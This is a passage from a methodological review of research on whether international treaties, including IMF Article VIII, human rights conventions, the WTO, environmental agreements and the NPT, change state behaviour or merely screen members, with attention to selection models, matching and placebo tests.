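Simmons therefore used a regression, which estimates how one factor is related to an outcome while holding others fixed. The model controlled for swings in the prices of a country's exports and imports, its balance of payments, currency reserves, growth and use of IMF credit, and the time since it last restricted payments. For two otherwise similar states that had restricted payments recently, the estimated probability of restrictions was 87 per cent for the non-signatory and 69 per cent for the signatory, a difference of 18 points.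 The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a state's last restriction and was close to zero by the sixth year.

Simmons thinks this timing supports the argument about reputation. The first years after a government lifts restrictions are the riskiest, because the economy may still be unstable and the officials who ran the controls are still in place. If the promise keeps a government from restoring the restrictions during those years, habit can keep it from doing so later.

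The model did not account for the fact that states choose whether to sign. Simmons acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that there was no obvious way to correct for it but that, according to a reviewer, the economic variables probably did so. They would do so only if no unmeasured factor made a government both more willing to sign and less inclined to impose restrictions.

### Correcting for what nobody measured

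Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, thought that factors missing from the data affected both whether governments accepted the rule and whether they complied with it. Some governments are more committed than others to the liberal economic policies that the IMF favours, or care more about being in good standing with the Fund. Researchers on IMF loans had called such factors "political will", and no dataset records them.

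The IMF's own procedure adds to the problem. In its yearly consultations, the Fund first presses a member government to remove its restrictions, and usually suggests signing only once the government has removed most of them. The Fund therefore selects signatories that already comply.

Von Stein used Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 states between 1967 and 1997. She found that the share of future signatories restricting payments fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent in the four years before they signed. Even after allowing for economic conditions, she could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed. Future signatories also restricted payments less than states that never signed, even many years before they signed.

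To correct for the missing factor, von Stein built a selection model, adapting a method that the economist James Heckman had introduced in the 1970s. Such a model estimates joining and behaviour together and lets their unmeasured causes be related. Hers has three equations, which in simplified form are:

readiness to sign = measured factors + *u*

a signatory's tendency to restrict = measured factors + *e*₁

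a non-signatory's tendency to restrict = measured factors + *e*₂

A state signs if its readiness is above zero, and it restricts payments if its tendency to do so is above zero. Signatories and non-signatories have separate equations because a signatory that restricts payments breaks a promise, while a non-signatory only changes its policy. The terms *u*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for everything that affects these decisions but is missing from the data. If political will makes governments both more ready to sign and less inclined to restrict payments, *u* will tend to be high where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are low.

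For signatories, von Stein estimated the correlation between *u* and *e*₁ at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a state's unmeasured readiness to sign is one standard deviation above average, its unmeasured tendency to restrict will typically be about half a standard deviation below average. If the economy of such a signatory would alone give it an even chance of restricting payments, the model lowers that chance to about 26 per cent. An ordinary regression would count some of this drop as an effect of signing.

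The correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting payments can be estimated from states that sign although their economies make it look unlikely. Something outside the data has presumably pushed them to sign. If they also restrict payments less than expected given their economies, it is reasonable to infer that the same hidden factor lies behind both. This inference requires a good prediction of who will sign and an assumption that the hidden factors follow a joint bell curve.

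The correlation for non-signatories was −0.34, which could be due to chance. Von Stein suggests this difference makes sense because the IMF can keep unready states from signing but cannot force ready ones to sign.

She then made two estimates of the probability that the average non-signatory would restrict payments, one with the equation for non-signatories and one with the equation for signatories. Signing reduced the probability by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state opened its payments, and by almost nothing after that. She calculated that selection accounts for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect estimated with the standard model. She concluded that Article VIII serves mainly to screen states, because the effort of qualifying (a cost before joining, in Fearon's terms) deters governments that would not comply.

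### Compliance before signing

The fall from 70 to 31 per cent can support either side of the dispute. Von Stein takes it to show that states sign because they have already stopped restricting payments. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, suggest that some states stopped because they were going to sign. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise has reason to make sure it can keep the promise before making it. If this behaviour, called anticipatory compliance, is common, the treaty starts to change states' behaviour before they sign, and Simmons's original estimate of its effect was too low.

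Von Stein anticipated this objection and gave several reasons for rejecting it. If signing put a government's reputation at risk, the IMF would press for early signatures to get restrictions removed, but in practice it presses for removal first. States are also less likely to restrict payments in the year they sign than in later years, and a government that had spent four years building a reputation would be unlikely to damage it so soon. Future signatories were different long before they considered signing. Finally, she found that the treaty had little effect once she corrected for selection, although it should have had one if reputation mattered.

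These points establish that screening took place, but they do not rule out anticipatory compliance. A long-standing difference between future signatories and other states cannot explain why the future signatories changed course about four years before signing. The IMF's procedure might explain it. If the Fund will welcome a government's signature only after it has lifted restrictions, a government that wants the standing that comes with Article VIII has a motive to lift them. The relapse after signing fits this account quite well, because a state that lifted restrictions in order to qualify has less reason to keep them off once it has qualified. If this account is right, the entry requirement restrained these states more than fear for their reputation did. But a government might equally have turned to free markets for reasons of its own and signed later because it had nothing left to give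 up, which would produce the same timing.

Part of this disagreement is about which counterfactual to use. Anticipatory compliance may count as an effect of the treaty if a state's conduct is compared with what it would have done had Article VIII never existed, but not if it is compared with what the same state would have done from the signing date onwards without signing. The estimates by Simmons, by von Stein and by Simmons and Hopkins are all based on the second comparison, because they take each state's recent record of restrictions as given. They therefore leave out any anticipatory compliance.

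Simmons and Hopkins also reject the choice between constraining and screening in von Stein's title. A treaty that binds its members ought to deter governments that expect to break it, so anyone who believes that treaties constrain should also expect evidence of screening. Even a sincere government will face crises it did not foresee when it signed, and the fear of being seen to break its word may then stop it from imposing restrictions. A treaty can both screen and constrain, as in Martin's model, so von Stein's correlation cannot settle how much Article VIII constrains. That has to be judged by the size of the effect that remains after the correction.

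### How much of the difference was selection?

Simmons and Hopkins doubt that von Stein's model measures that remaining effect reliably. Selection models depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, such as the joint bell curve, and hers makes that assumption twice. A selection model is more reliable when it includes a factor that affects whether a state signs but has no other connection with its restrictions. Von Stein's signing equation includes several variables that she left out of her other two equations, but she does not explain why they would affect restrictions only through signing.

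Simmons and Hopkins's most specific criticism concerns one variable. Signing happens once and is permanent, so the years after it hold no information about the decision. To keep those years from influencing the signing equation, von Stein added a variable that equals 1 in every year after a state signed and 0 otherwise. But only signatories can score 1, so a score of 1 perfectly predicts that a state has signed. For 1,232 observations, the model's estimated probability of having signed was above 99.9999 per cent. Simmons and Hopkins show that valid estimates do not exist for a model like this, and that more data would not help.

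Their count also raises a question about the correlation of −0.53. If a model treats a signature as certain, no unexplained part of the signature is left to correlate with behaviour. If the 1,232 near-certain cases are all among Von Stein's 1,288 observations of signatories, only 56 observations remain for estimating the correlation. Those must come mostly from the year of signing, when the IMF generally refused to let a new signatory keep its restrictions. So the correlation may reflect the Fund's entry requirement more than any lasting difference in political will.

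Von Stein had also changed several parts of Simmons's model at once and attributed the whole difference in results to selection. Simmons and Hopkins examined the changes separately. The table gives their estimates for a state one year after its last restriction. The intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Model | Reduction in the probability of restricting, in points | 95 per cent interval |
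|---|---|---|
| Simmons's type of model (logit) | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| A probit model instead | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's approach to time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Separate equations, correlations set to zero | 16.4 | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Separate equations, correlations estimated | 12.9 | −3.5 to 28.5 |

Logit and probit are two standard formulas for turning a score into a probability, and few researchers strongly prefer one. The bigger change is in how the model accounts for time, since a state that restricted payments last year is much more likely to do so this year than one that stopped a decade ago. Simmons used a smooth curve, and von Stein used separate yes-or-no variables for the most recent years. With von Stein's approach to time, Simmons's model gives 12.4 points without any correction for hidden factors, almost the same as the full selection model.

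The cleanest test is to set both correlations to zero, which removes the correction for selection and leaves the rest of von Stein's model unchanged. For states that had restricted payments within the past year, the estimated effect was 13.7 percentage points without the correction and 9.8 with it. Simmons and Hopkins call this difference minor. That slightly understates it, since the correction removes more than a quarter of the effect, but the reduction is still far less than 95 per cent.

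The same test shows that most of the effect had disappeared before von Stein corrected for selection, so the correction cannot have removed it. With the correlations at zero, the estimate for states two years past their last restriction was already down to 2.3 points, whereas Simmons had found a peak of 27 points at that stage.

This answers one objection to Simmons's argument but exposes it to another. Von Stein had good reason to avoid the smooth curve, because restrictions were so common in the data that two of the terms describing the curve came out identical. Simmons and Hopkins accept that both approaches are reasonable and admit that the original results were sensitive to the choice. The estimate halves when a researcher counts the years differently, which makes it a shaky basis for any claim about treaties, so the figure of 27 points should probably not be quoted without that warning.

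Von Stein and Simmons also asked slightly different questions. Von Stein estimated how signing would affect the average non-signatory. But to judge whether a treaty restrains its members, we need its effect on signatories, which is *m*₀ − *m* in the earlier equation. When Simmons and Hopkins used von Stein's model to calculate this effect for states that had recently restricted payments, they got 14 points instead of 10.

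Even the smaller estimates are not trivial. In one, a state that ended its last restriction a year ago has a 24 per cent chance of reimposing restrictions if it has not signed and an 11 per cent chance if it has. Von Stein describes an effect of about this size as limited, but Simmons and Hopkins point out that it cuts the risk by more than half.

### Pairing signatories with similar states

Simmons and Hopkins criticised one method and offered another, called matching. The researcher looks for a non-signatory that resembles each signatory in every measured respect, then compares what the two states did. Unlike the first method, matching doesn't use equations for hidden factors.

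They cut the data into six-year windows. Each of the 66 signatories had one window, which covered the four years before it signed, the year of signing and the year after. The 1,634 windows in which a state did not sign served as possible comparisons. There were so many because the windows overlapped, so a state that never signed in the 30 years of data supplied 25 of them.

Few of these windows were useful. For each one, Simmons and Hopkins calculated a propensity score, the probability that a state with those characteristics would sign in the fifth year. The average was 43 per cent for the signatories and 2 per cent for the comparison windows, so most non-signatories were very different from states about to sign. Simmons and Hopkins paired only windows with the same number of years of restrictions before the signing date and nearly the same propensity score. They found matches for between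 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. The number varies because the data had gaps, which they filled in five different ways.

They also tried to measure political will indirectly. A government determined to open its economy should show this in its other policies, so they included whether it had freed capital movements and whether it belonged to the GATT or the WTO. States that had freed capital movements were about five times as likely to sign in a given year, so this seems to be a sensible indicator. The matched groups were closely balanced on this indicator.

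In the year of signing, signatories were 17.7 points less likely than their partners to restrict payments, with an interval from −0.7 to 35.6. In the year after, the difference was 24.2 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1. As Simmons and Hopkins stress, 24.2 is much closer to Simmons's original estimate than to von Stein's 13 points, but the interval includes 13 as well. With so few pairs, matching can show that there was probably some effect, but not whether Simmons's or von Stein's estimate of its size is right.

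The result also applies to an unusual set of signatories. In the first of the five matched samples, 66 per cent of them still restricted payments in the year before they signed. Simmons and Hopkins cite this as a sign that compliance before signing was less common than von Stein had claimed. But matching had dropped about a third of the signatories, presumably including many that had already opened their payments and had no close counterpart among the non-signatories. Among those that remained, the IMF's screening had done relatively little and there was a lot left for the treaty to change, so the effect on a typical signatory could well be smaller.

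Matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences between countries, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Two countries might have the same reserves, growth, trade policy and history of restrictions, but only one appoints a reforming finance minister, who lifts the restrictions and signs Article VIII in the same year. Matching would treat the countries as equivalent and attribute the whole difference in their restrictions to the signature, although the minister might have lifted them anyway. The IMF generally expected states to lift their restrictions before signing, so a signature nearly always came with a decision to liberalise, and the matched comparison cannot separate the two.

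Simmons and Hopkins answer that matching at least produces a list of paired states. Someone who knows the countries can go through the list and ask why one state signed and its partner did not, whereas a selection model reduces the hidden factor to a single correlation. They did not examine the pairs this way themselves.

Researchers still have doubts about both methods. *IMF Programs and Growth* (2026), a reanalysis of studies of the Fund's loans, treats results from selection models with caution because such models are fragile. It also warns that matching can still give biased results if an unmeasured commitment to reform affects both which governments join IMF programmes and how their economies grow.

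### When another government inherits the promise

Another way to study political will is to look for moments when it probably changed. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) examines compliance after a country's executive moves to the left or right. Earlier studies had left out such shifts, although a new governing party may want quite different economic policies from the one that signed.

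Grieco and colleagues also used matching, but they used a genetic algorithm to find good comparisons. The algorithm tries many ways of weighting the characteristics of states, keeps and recombines the ones that work best, and repeats this until signatories and non-signatories look as similar as possible. The researchers then estimated the effect of Article VIII with and without a change in the executive's political orientation. A shift from right to left weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

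This is a sharper test of pure screening than the earlier ones. If signatories comply only because their governments wanted to comply anyway, the treaty should stop mattering once those governments lose office. Von Stein had drawn this conclusion, writing that the commitment seems to have little constraining power if there is a change in the conditions that led a state to sign. The new government did not choose to sign and cannot withdraw the signature. It is like Bressler's third kind of NPT member, whose leaders inherit a ratification they regret, except that an NPT member may leave.

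The weakening also shows that some of the apparent effect of Article VIII depended on who was in power. A study that ignores changes of government will average cases where the effect is strong with cases where it is weak.

However, party orientation is only a rough guide to what a government wants. A left-wing government may be content with open payments. This is perhaps more likely in countries that sign, if their main parties tend to agree on the matter already. In that case, a new government would keep the promise because it shared the old one's preferences.

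The new government may also be unable to restore restrictions on payments. Simmons notes that the bureaucracy needed to run them gradually disappears after a state lifts them. She also found that signatories with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to break the rule. If a government keeps payments open because nobody is left to control them, the cause is the earlier decision to liberalise, and Article VIII had an effect only if it contributed to that decision.

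### How far the evidence goes

The evidence of screening is strong and does not depend on any one model. States that sign restrict payments less than other states long before signing, and their propensity scores are about twenty times as high as those of the states they would be grouped with in a naive comparison. Simmons and Hopkins accept this, as does von Stein.

There is also fairly good evidence of some constraint. The estimates for the first years after a state lifts its restrictions all suggest that signing makes a return to restrictions less likely, and the finding about changes of government is hard to explain if the promise has no force. The best guess from the regressions is that signing lowers the risk of a return soon after lifting restrictions by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Matching suggests a larger effect, but for a smaller and less typical group. After those first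 years, the models show little sign of any effect, partly because states that have kept payments open for several years rarely restrict them again, whether or not they have signed.

The agreement among the studies is less reassuring than it looks, because Simmons, von Stein, and Simmons and Hopkins all analysed the same countries and years, and any flaw in those records would affect all three. None of them could observe political will directly. If governments tend to sign at the moment they reform, even an effect of 10 points may be too high. Compliance in anticipation of signing would make the same figure too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

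Article VIII is also easier to study than most treaties. Shortages of foreign currency are common, so even willing governments are sometimes tempted to break the rule, and researchers can see what they do. There are more than a thousand yearly observations each for signatories and non-signatories. Even so, about a third of the signatories had no suitable match, and the interval around the main matching result was nearly 40 points wide.

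## Statistical tests on human rights, trade and environmental treaties

Some later researchers tried to measure the political will that those studying Article VIII could not observe. Others examined how often the usual methods show a treaty effect that is really due to a hidden factor.

### Measuring the wish to join

Much of this work concerns three United Nations treaties: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, and the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (the women's convention). *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (Daniel Hill, 2010) compared members of each treaty with matched non-members. Members of the women's convention respected women's rights more than their matches did, but members of the other two treaties abused their citizens more than their matches did.

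Because a ban on torture is unlikely to cause torture, Hill's result suggests that members differed from the non-members they were matched with in some way the data did not capture. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu looked for this difference in the other treaties each state had joined.

Political scientists place American legislators on a scale from left to right by looking at which of them vote together. Lupu treated states as the legislators and treaties as the bills. Each state has one position on a map, and each treaty has two, one for joining and one for staying out. In simplified form, a state joins when

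distance to the joining position + chance influences < distance to the staying-out position

A computer adjusts the positions on the map until they reproduce actual ratifications as closely as possible. Each state's position summarises its preferences about joining treaties, and the map gives the probability that it will join any given treaty. Lupu used these probabilities to match members of a treaty with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

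Suppose the map has one dimension, with joining a torture convention at 1 and staying out at 0. States above 0.5 will usually join. A member at 0.8 is a good match for a non-member at 0.75, which may have stayed out only because its parliament was slow to vote. The same member is a poor match for a non-member at 0.1, even if the two have the same income, population and form of government.

With this correction, Lupu still found that the women's convention improved respect for women's rights, but he found no significant effect, good or bad, for the other two treaties. The apparent harm in Hill's results therefore probably came from selection. Among states with similar measured characteristics, those more inclined to join treaties seem to have been more abusive. That could happen if repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and expect no penalty for breaking them.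 Selection seems to have made these two treaties look worse than they are, whereas the usual worry about the NPT is that selection makes it look better than it is.

Lupu's map measures how willing states are to join treaties in general, which is only part of political will. It would not capture a new government's determination to stop its police from torturing prisoners, so the convention's estimated effect could include reforms that the government would have made anyway.

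### A treaty that should have no effect

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. They collected 16 studies of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They then reran all 94 statistical models from those studies, adding a variable for whether the country belonged to the GATT or the WTO.

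A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10 per cent of the time. A sound method should therefore have shown a significant effect of membership in nine or ten of the 94 models. The method tested showed one in 34 per cent of them, and in 25 models the result was strong enough that chance would produce it less than 1 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, the results mean that joining the trade organisation reduces torture by 4.3 per cent and lengthens life by about 2 per cent.

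Trade may really have some of these effects, for example by making countries richer. So Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which requires licences for trade in certain animals and plants. Joining CITES still had a "significant" effect in 27 per cent of the models. One result implied that it reduces the probability of political instability by 43 per cent.

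They then tried the standard corrections for hidden factors. Country fixed effects give each country its own baseline, so the model compares each country with itself over time. Year fixed effects give each year its own baseline, and country trends let each country improve or decline at its own steady pace. The table shows how often each treaty appeared to have an effect.

| Correction | WTO | CITES |
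|---|---|---|
| As in the original studies | 34% | 27% |
| None | 44% | 35% |
| Country fixed effects | 29% | 36% |
| Year fixed effects | 36% | 42% |
| Country and year fixed effects | 20% | 25% |
| Country trends | 17% | 26% |
| Country trends and country fixed effects | 20% | 31% |
| Matching | 31% | 22% |

No correction brought the false-positive rate for either treaty down to 10 per cent. Matching removed 14 false positives for the WTO but created 12 new ones. It did no better in the models where members and non-members were most alike on measured characteristics after matching.

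A reasonable correction can make an estimate less accurate if it removes only one of several hidden factors that partly cancel out. Suppose one factor raises an estimate by 3 points and another lowers it by 2, so the estimate is 1 point too high. If a researcher corrects only for the second factor, the estimate will be 3 points too high.

These rates weaken every positive finding about a treaty, by an amount that depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose that half of all treaties have a real effect, and that a study detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time. If treaties with no effect produce a significant result 10 per cent of the time, a significant result is 89 per cent likely to reflect a real effect. If they produce one 34 per cent of the time, the likelihood falls to 70 per cent. For a sceptic who thinks that only one treaty in five has an effect, the corresponding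 figures are 67 and 37 per cent, so the sceptic can reasonably doubt the conclusion of a study while accepting that it is competent.

The figure of 34 per cent is not a universal error rate. The 94 models come from only 16 studies, nine of which produced no false positives, so a few misleading datasets may account for many of the false positives. However, most of the 16 studies were not about joining treaties, and Chaudoin and colleagues warn that false positives may be more common in studies of ratification, because the same government decides whether to ratify and whether to comply.

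### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Chaudoin and colleagues do not think any statistical technique will remove the problem. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. Their version adapts a method that the economists Altonji, Elder and Taber devised to study Catholic schools, and it uses the measured factors as a yardstick for the unmeasured ones:

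sensitivity ratio = hidden difference needed to explain the whole effect ÷ hidden difference expected if unmeasured factors sort states as strongly as measured ones

A ratio of 2 means that selection on hidden factors would have to be twice as strong as selection on the measured ones to account for the whole result. If the ratio is below 1, hidden selection could account for it even if it were weaker than the measured selection.

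One suspicious result was that WTO membership raises government revenue by about 3.7 per cent of GDP, even though the WTO restrains tariffs, which bring in revenue. A likelier explanation is that well-run states collect taxes better and are also more likely to join.

To test this, Chaudoin and colleagues first worked out how large a hidden difference would produce the whole effect. They multiplied the estimate of 3.684 by 0.634, the share of the variation in membership that the measured factors leave unexplained. This gives 2.34. The hidden difference to expect comes from the measured factors. The part of revenue that these factors predict is 0.784 higher for members than for non-members, and its variance is 7.262. The variance of the part they fail to predict is 30.20. If both parts sort states equally strongly, the hidden difference should be

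0.784 ÷ 7.262 × 30.20 = 3.26

The ratio is 2.34 ÷ 3.26, or 0.72, so a hidden factor about seven-tenths as strong as the measured ones would be enough. Quality of government could easily be that strong.

They also tested a result they had reason to believe, Allee and Scalera's finding that countries which went through a demanding process to join the trade organisation later traded 65 per cent more. The ratio was 1.89, so selection on unmeasured factors would have to be nearly twice as strong as selection on measured ones to explain the increase.

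The ratio depends heavily on which measured factors are used for comparison. The 0.72 for revenue uses only five, such as democracy, population and income per person, which earlier research had linked to WTO membership. Using every variable in the original model, including some unrelated to joining, raises the ratio to 1.41 and makes the same doubtful result look sound. Chaudoin and colleagues conclude that researchers need a good theory of why states join before they can use the test. But researchers can also choose factors that produce the result they want, so a ratio is weak evidence unless they justify their choice.

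Matching studies often use a different test, devised by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It calculates how much an unmeasured factor would have to raise members' odds of joining, relative to those of their matches, before the result no longer held. If the factor would have to double those odds, the reader must judge whether such a factor exists. Chaudoin and colleagues find it quite plausible that a sincere commitment to human rights could double a state's odds of signing a human rights treaty.

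### Improvement that began before the treaty

Giving each country its own trend was the most successful correction in the WTO tests, which suggests that many of the false positives came from countries that were already changing when they joined. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that much of the favorable evidence on human rights treaties rests on the same mistake of crediting treaties with changes that had already begun.

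States almost never leave these treaties, so a state's years as a member generally come after its years as a non-member. Human rights have improved by many measures over the decades. Global scores for state repression, for instance, began to improve in the 1970s, before any state could join the Convention against Torture. A researcher who compares years of membership with other years is therefore partly comparing recent years with earlier ones, and will tend to find an improvement whether or not the treaty caused it.

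Chilton and Posner plotted how countries treated their citizens in the ten years before and after they ratified each of the three treaties that Hill and Lupu had studied. Where treatment was improving, the improvement generally began before ratification and did not speed up afterwards.

They then ran regressions on seven pairs of treaties and outcomes. Some outcomes came from the ratings that Hill and Lupu had used, such as a score for torture from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none). Five of the seven pairs showed a significant improvement after ratification with no controls, and four did with controls for income, population and democracy. Next, they tested each pair with five models that account for trends in different ways. Only five of these 35 tests showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would give about two if the models' uncertainty estimates were correct.

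There is reason to think they did not. A country's record this year closely resembles its record last year, so 20 years of data contain much less information than 20 independent observations would. Chilton and Posner checked the five positive results by shuffling the dates of ratification among countries. Albania, which joined the women's convention in 1994, might receive the year 2000, for example. They did this 1,000 times, rerunning the regressions each time. For four of the five results, the false dates often gave estimates at least as extreme as the real dates did. The exception was the effect of the women's convention on women's political rights, which was among the most extreme 10 per cent of estimates but not the most extreme 5 per cent.

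The women's convention is thus the only one of the three treaties with reasonably favorable results in Hill, in Lupu, and in Chilton and Posner. The evidence for it is still modest, because in tests on women's economic, social and political rights, only the result for political rights held up.

Chilton and Posner show that many positive findings are fragile, but they do not show that the treaties have no effect. One of their five models measures only the change right after ratification, and another extends only a few years further. Controlling for each country's trend can also hide a benefit that builds up slowly, because the gradual improvement gets counted as part of the trend. Improvement before ratification might be anticipatory compliance, a possibility that Simmons and Hopkins raised about Article VIII.

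Ratification may also be the wrong event to study. *The Future of Human Rights Scholarship* (2018) describes research by Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons on the reports that members of the women's convention send to its supervising committee. They found that reporting significantly improved respect for women's rights. If so, a comparison based on the date of ratification would average members that report seriously with those that do not. But governments also choose whether to report, so selection could affect this result.

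Another difficulty is that states join in different years. In the usual model with country and year fixed effects, states that joined early partly serve as the comparison for states that join late. In *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that this can distort the estimate when an effect grows over time. Suppose a treaty improves a member's score by 1 point every year. State A joined four years ago, and state B joins now. This year both scores rise by 1 point, so the comparison shows no effect for B, although the treaty caused both improvements. This error could explain some of the missing effects in the human rights studies. Newer methods avoid it by comparing each member only with states that have not yet joined, but few such states remain for treaties that nearly every state has ratified.

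### What more than two hundred studies found

Poirier, Hoffman and several colleagues published the largest attempt to combine this research in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier and Hoffman summarise it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team screened 24,096 records (Hoffman's figure, from an article for Democracy Without Borders) and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They pooled results from the 82 higher-quality studies.

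Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Some seemed to do harm. For example, the studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour.

The researchers compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without each of four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. One of the researchers told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism.

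The finding about enforcement seems to support Downs and colleagues, who argued that deep agreements need punishment. But screening would produce the same result if treaties with sanctions attract more willing members. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also did better, which may be because small groups write stricter rules or because they consist of states that already agree.

Poirier and Hoffman also report larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the social pressure of negotiating and signing changes governments' behavior more than the later legal steps do. But governments often sign soon after a change of policy, which would produce the same pattern.

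Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance, but it cannot remove an error that most of the studies share. Poirier and Hoffman note that two of the largest beneficial effects estimated for social and civil outcomes were reduced child labour and easier migration under the GATT. Those effects may be real, since trade can raise the incomes of poor families, but Chaudoin and colleagues obtained the same sort of result from a placebo test.

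To compare outcomes as different as emissions and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A small effect measured precisely can have the same Z-statistic as a large effect measured imprecisely, so the averages show how clearly an effect differs from zero, not its size. The finding that security treaties had no measurable effect therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from a particular security treaty.

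### Trade, where the evidence is strongest

Trade is the best-studied exception, although the research began in 2004 with the economist Andrew Rose finding little sign that GATT or WTO membership increased trade. Dozens of researchers tried to refute or explain his finding. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers that followed.

Most of the estimates come from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Researchers then test whether members trade more than the model predicts. The average estimate for two members is 0.21 on a logarithmic scale, which means 23 per cent more trade (*e*^0.21 − 1 = 0.23). When only one of the two countries belongs, the average is 14 per cent. The individual estimates for all pairs run from −5.67 to +8.01, so a single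 study is weak evidence of the effect of membership.

Such a collection would mislead if journals preferred striking results. Imprecise studies would tend to report larger effects, because only large effects would be statistically significant in them. Campos and colleagues found no clear sign of this, perhaps because the debate began with a null result and both sides had results to publish.

The choice of method made more difference. Many studies covered only trade between countries and left out domestic sales, which hides part of the effect because a country that opens to trade exports some of what it used to sell at home. When Campos and colleagues adjusted for this and other weaknesses, the average effect on trade between members rose to about 50 per cent.

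They also made their own estimates from data going back to 1948, which range from 38 to 54 per cent. The upper figure may include general growth in world trade that would have happened without the WTO. The lower figure excludes all growth in international trade common to every country. This probably removes too much, because worldwide tariff cuts under the GATT and WTO caused some of that growth.

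These models account for some kinds of selection by giving each pair of countries its own baseline, so the estimate does not rise merely because countries that always traded heavily joined. But, as with Article VIII, the models cannot separate the effect of joining from the effect of a decision to liberalise made at the same time. Some of that liberalisation can still be credited to the WTO, because applicants often have to carry out large reforms to get in. The finding that tougher terms of entry led to more trade supports this. On balance, the WTO probably does change what its members do, though they make some of the changes in order to join.

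### Pollution that was already falling

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on acid rain required its members to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, and together they cut them by more than 50 per cent. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova 2005) found that the protocol had no discernible effect on emissions after accounting for which states had ratified it. France, for example, was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power. Britain refused to join and still cut its emissions by about a third.

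Others think this test can miss the effect. Marc Levy argued in 1993 that the negotiations mattered more than the 30 per cent rule. In his account, shared research convinced some governments that acid rain was damaging their own lakes and forests, and public comparison embarrassed others. These influences could reach non-members too, so a comparison of members with non-members would not detect them.

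Climate agreements, too, may select states rather than restrain them. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the emissions of states that took on commitments under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement with those of states that did not. It uses a generalised synthetic control, which estimates what each participant would have emitted without the treaty from a weighted average of non-participants whose earlier emissions followed a similar path. Participants were mostly wealthy democracies that were likely to cut their emissions anyway, and neither treaty had a detectable effect.

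The method can detect an effect where there is one. When the study applied it to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits greenhouse gases called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), participants' HFC emissions fell sharply compared with the estimate. Participation in Kigali resembled participation in Paris, so the difference between the two results is hard to attribute to who joined.

The study's explanation is that Kigali's members can punish a state without hurting everyone else. Kigali amends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, and members of that treaty can restrict trade with outsiders. Under the Paris Agreement, a state that breaks its promise still benefits from everyone else's emissions cuts, and the others can retaliate only by polluting more, which harms them too. By this account, the WTO and the NPT both have the stronger kind of enforcement,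 because WTO members can close their markets to a state that cheats and NPT members can withhold help with civilian nuclear power.

There are reasons to be cautious about the estimated effect of Kigali. The amendment's ban on trade with non-members does not begin until 2033, so any effect so far must come from anticipation of the ban or from something else. The European Union had also ordered its own cut in HFCs in 2014, two years before governments agreed the amendment. A synthetic control accounts for the path of emissions before a treaty, but European law scheduled steeper cuts for later years, and those would look like an effect of Kigali even if the amendment had changed nothing.

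## Statistical tests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is harder to test than Article VIII or the human rights treaties because nearly every state has joined it, few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and those that try usually do so in secret. Many researchers have included the treaty in their statistical analyses anyway. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from existing differences between states that join and states that don't.

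### The earlier studies

Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 studies that estimated the relationship between NPT membership and proliferation. Bressler, who reproduces the list for CSIS, counts six that found less proliferation among members and seven that found mixed results or no significant relationship.

None of the 13 was designed to deal with selection. Researchers were mostly studying other causes of proliferation, such as military rivalries or imports of sensitive nuclear technology. They included treaty membership in their regressions as another yes-or-no variable, as if governments had not chosen whether to join.

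More than half of these studies found no clear benefit, which is a little surprising because selection should make the NPT look better than it is. The small number of nuclear programmes probably explains much of this, since a regression on so few cases can easily miss a real effect. A simple tally of studies then counts that null result against the treaty.

The 13 results are also less independent than they look. Gartzke and Kroenig wrote in their introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that most contributors who studied the spread of nuclear weapons used or improved the same standard measures. These measures came from Singh and Way (2004) and Jo and Gartzke (2007). If either source misdates a programme, the error passes into every study that relies on it.

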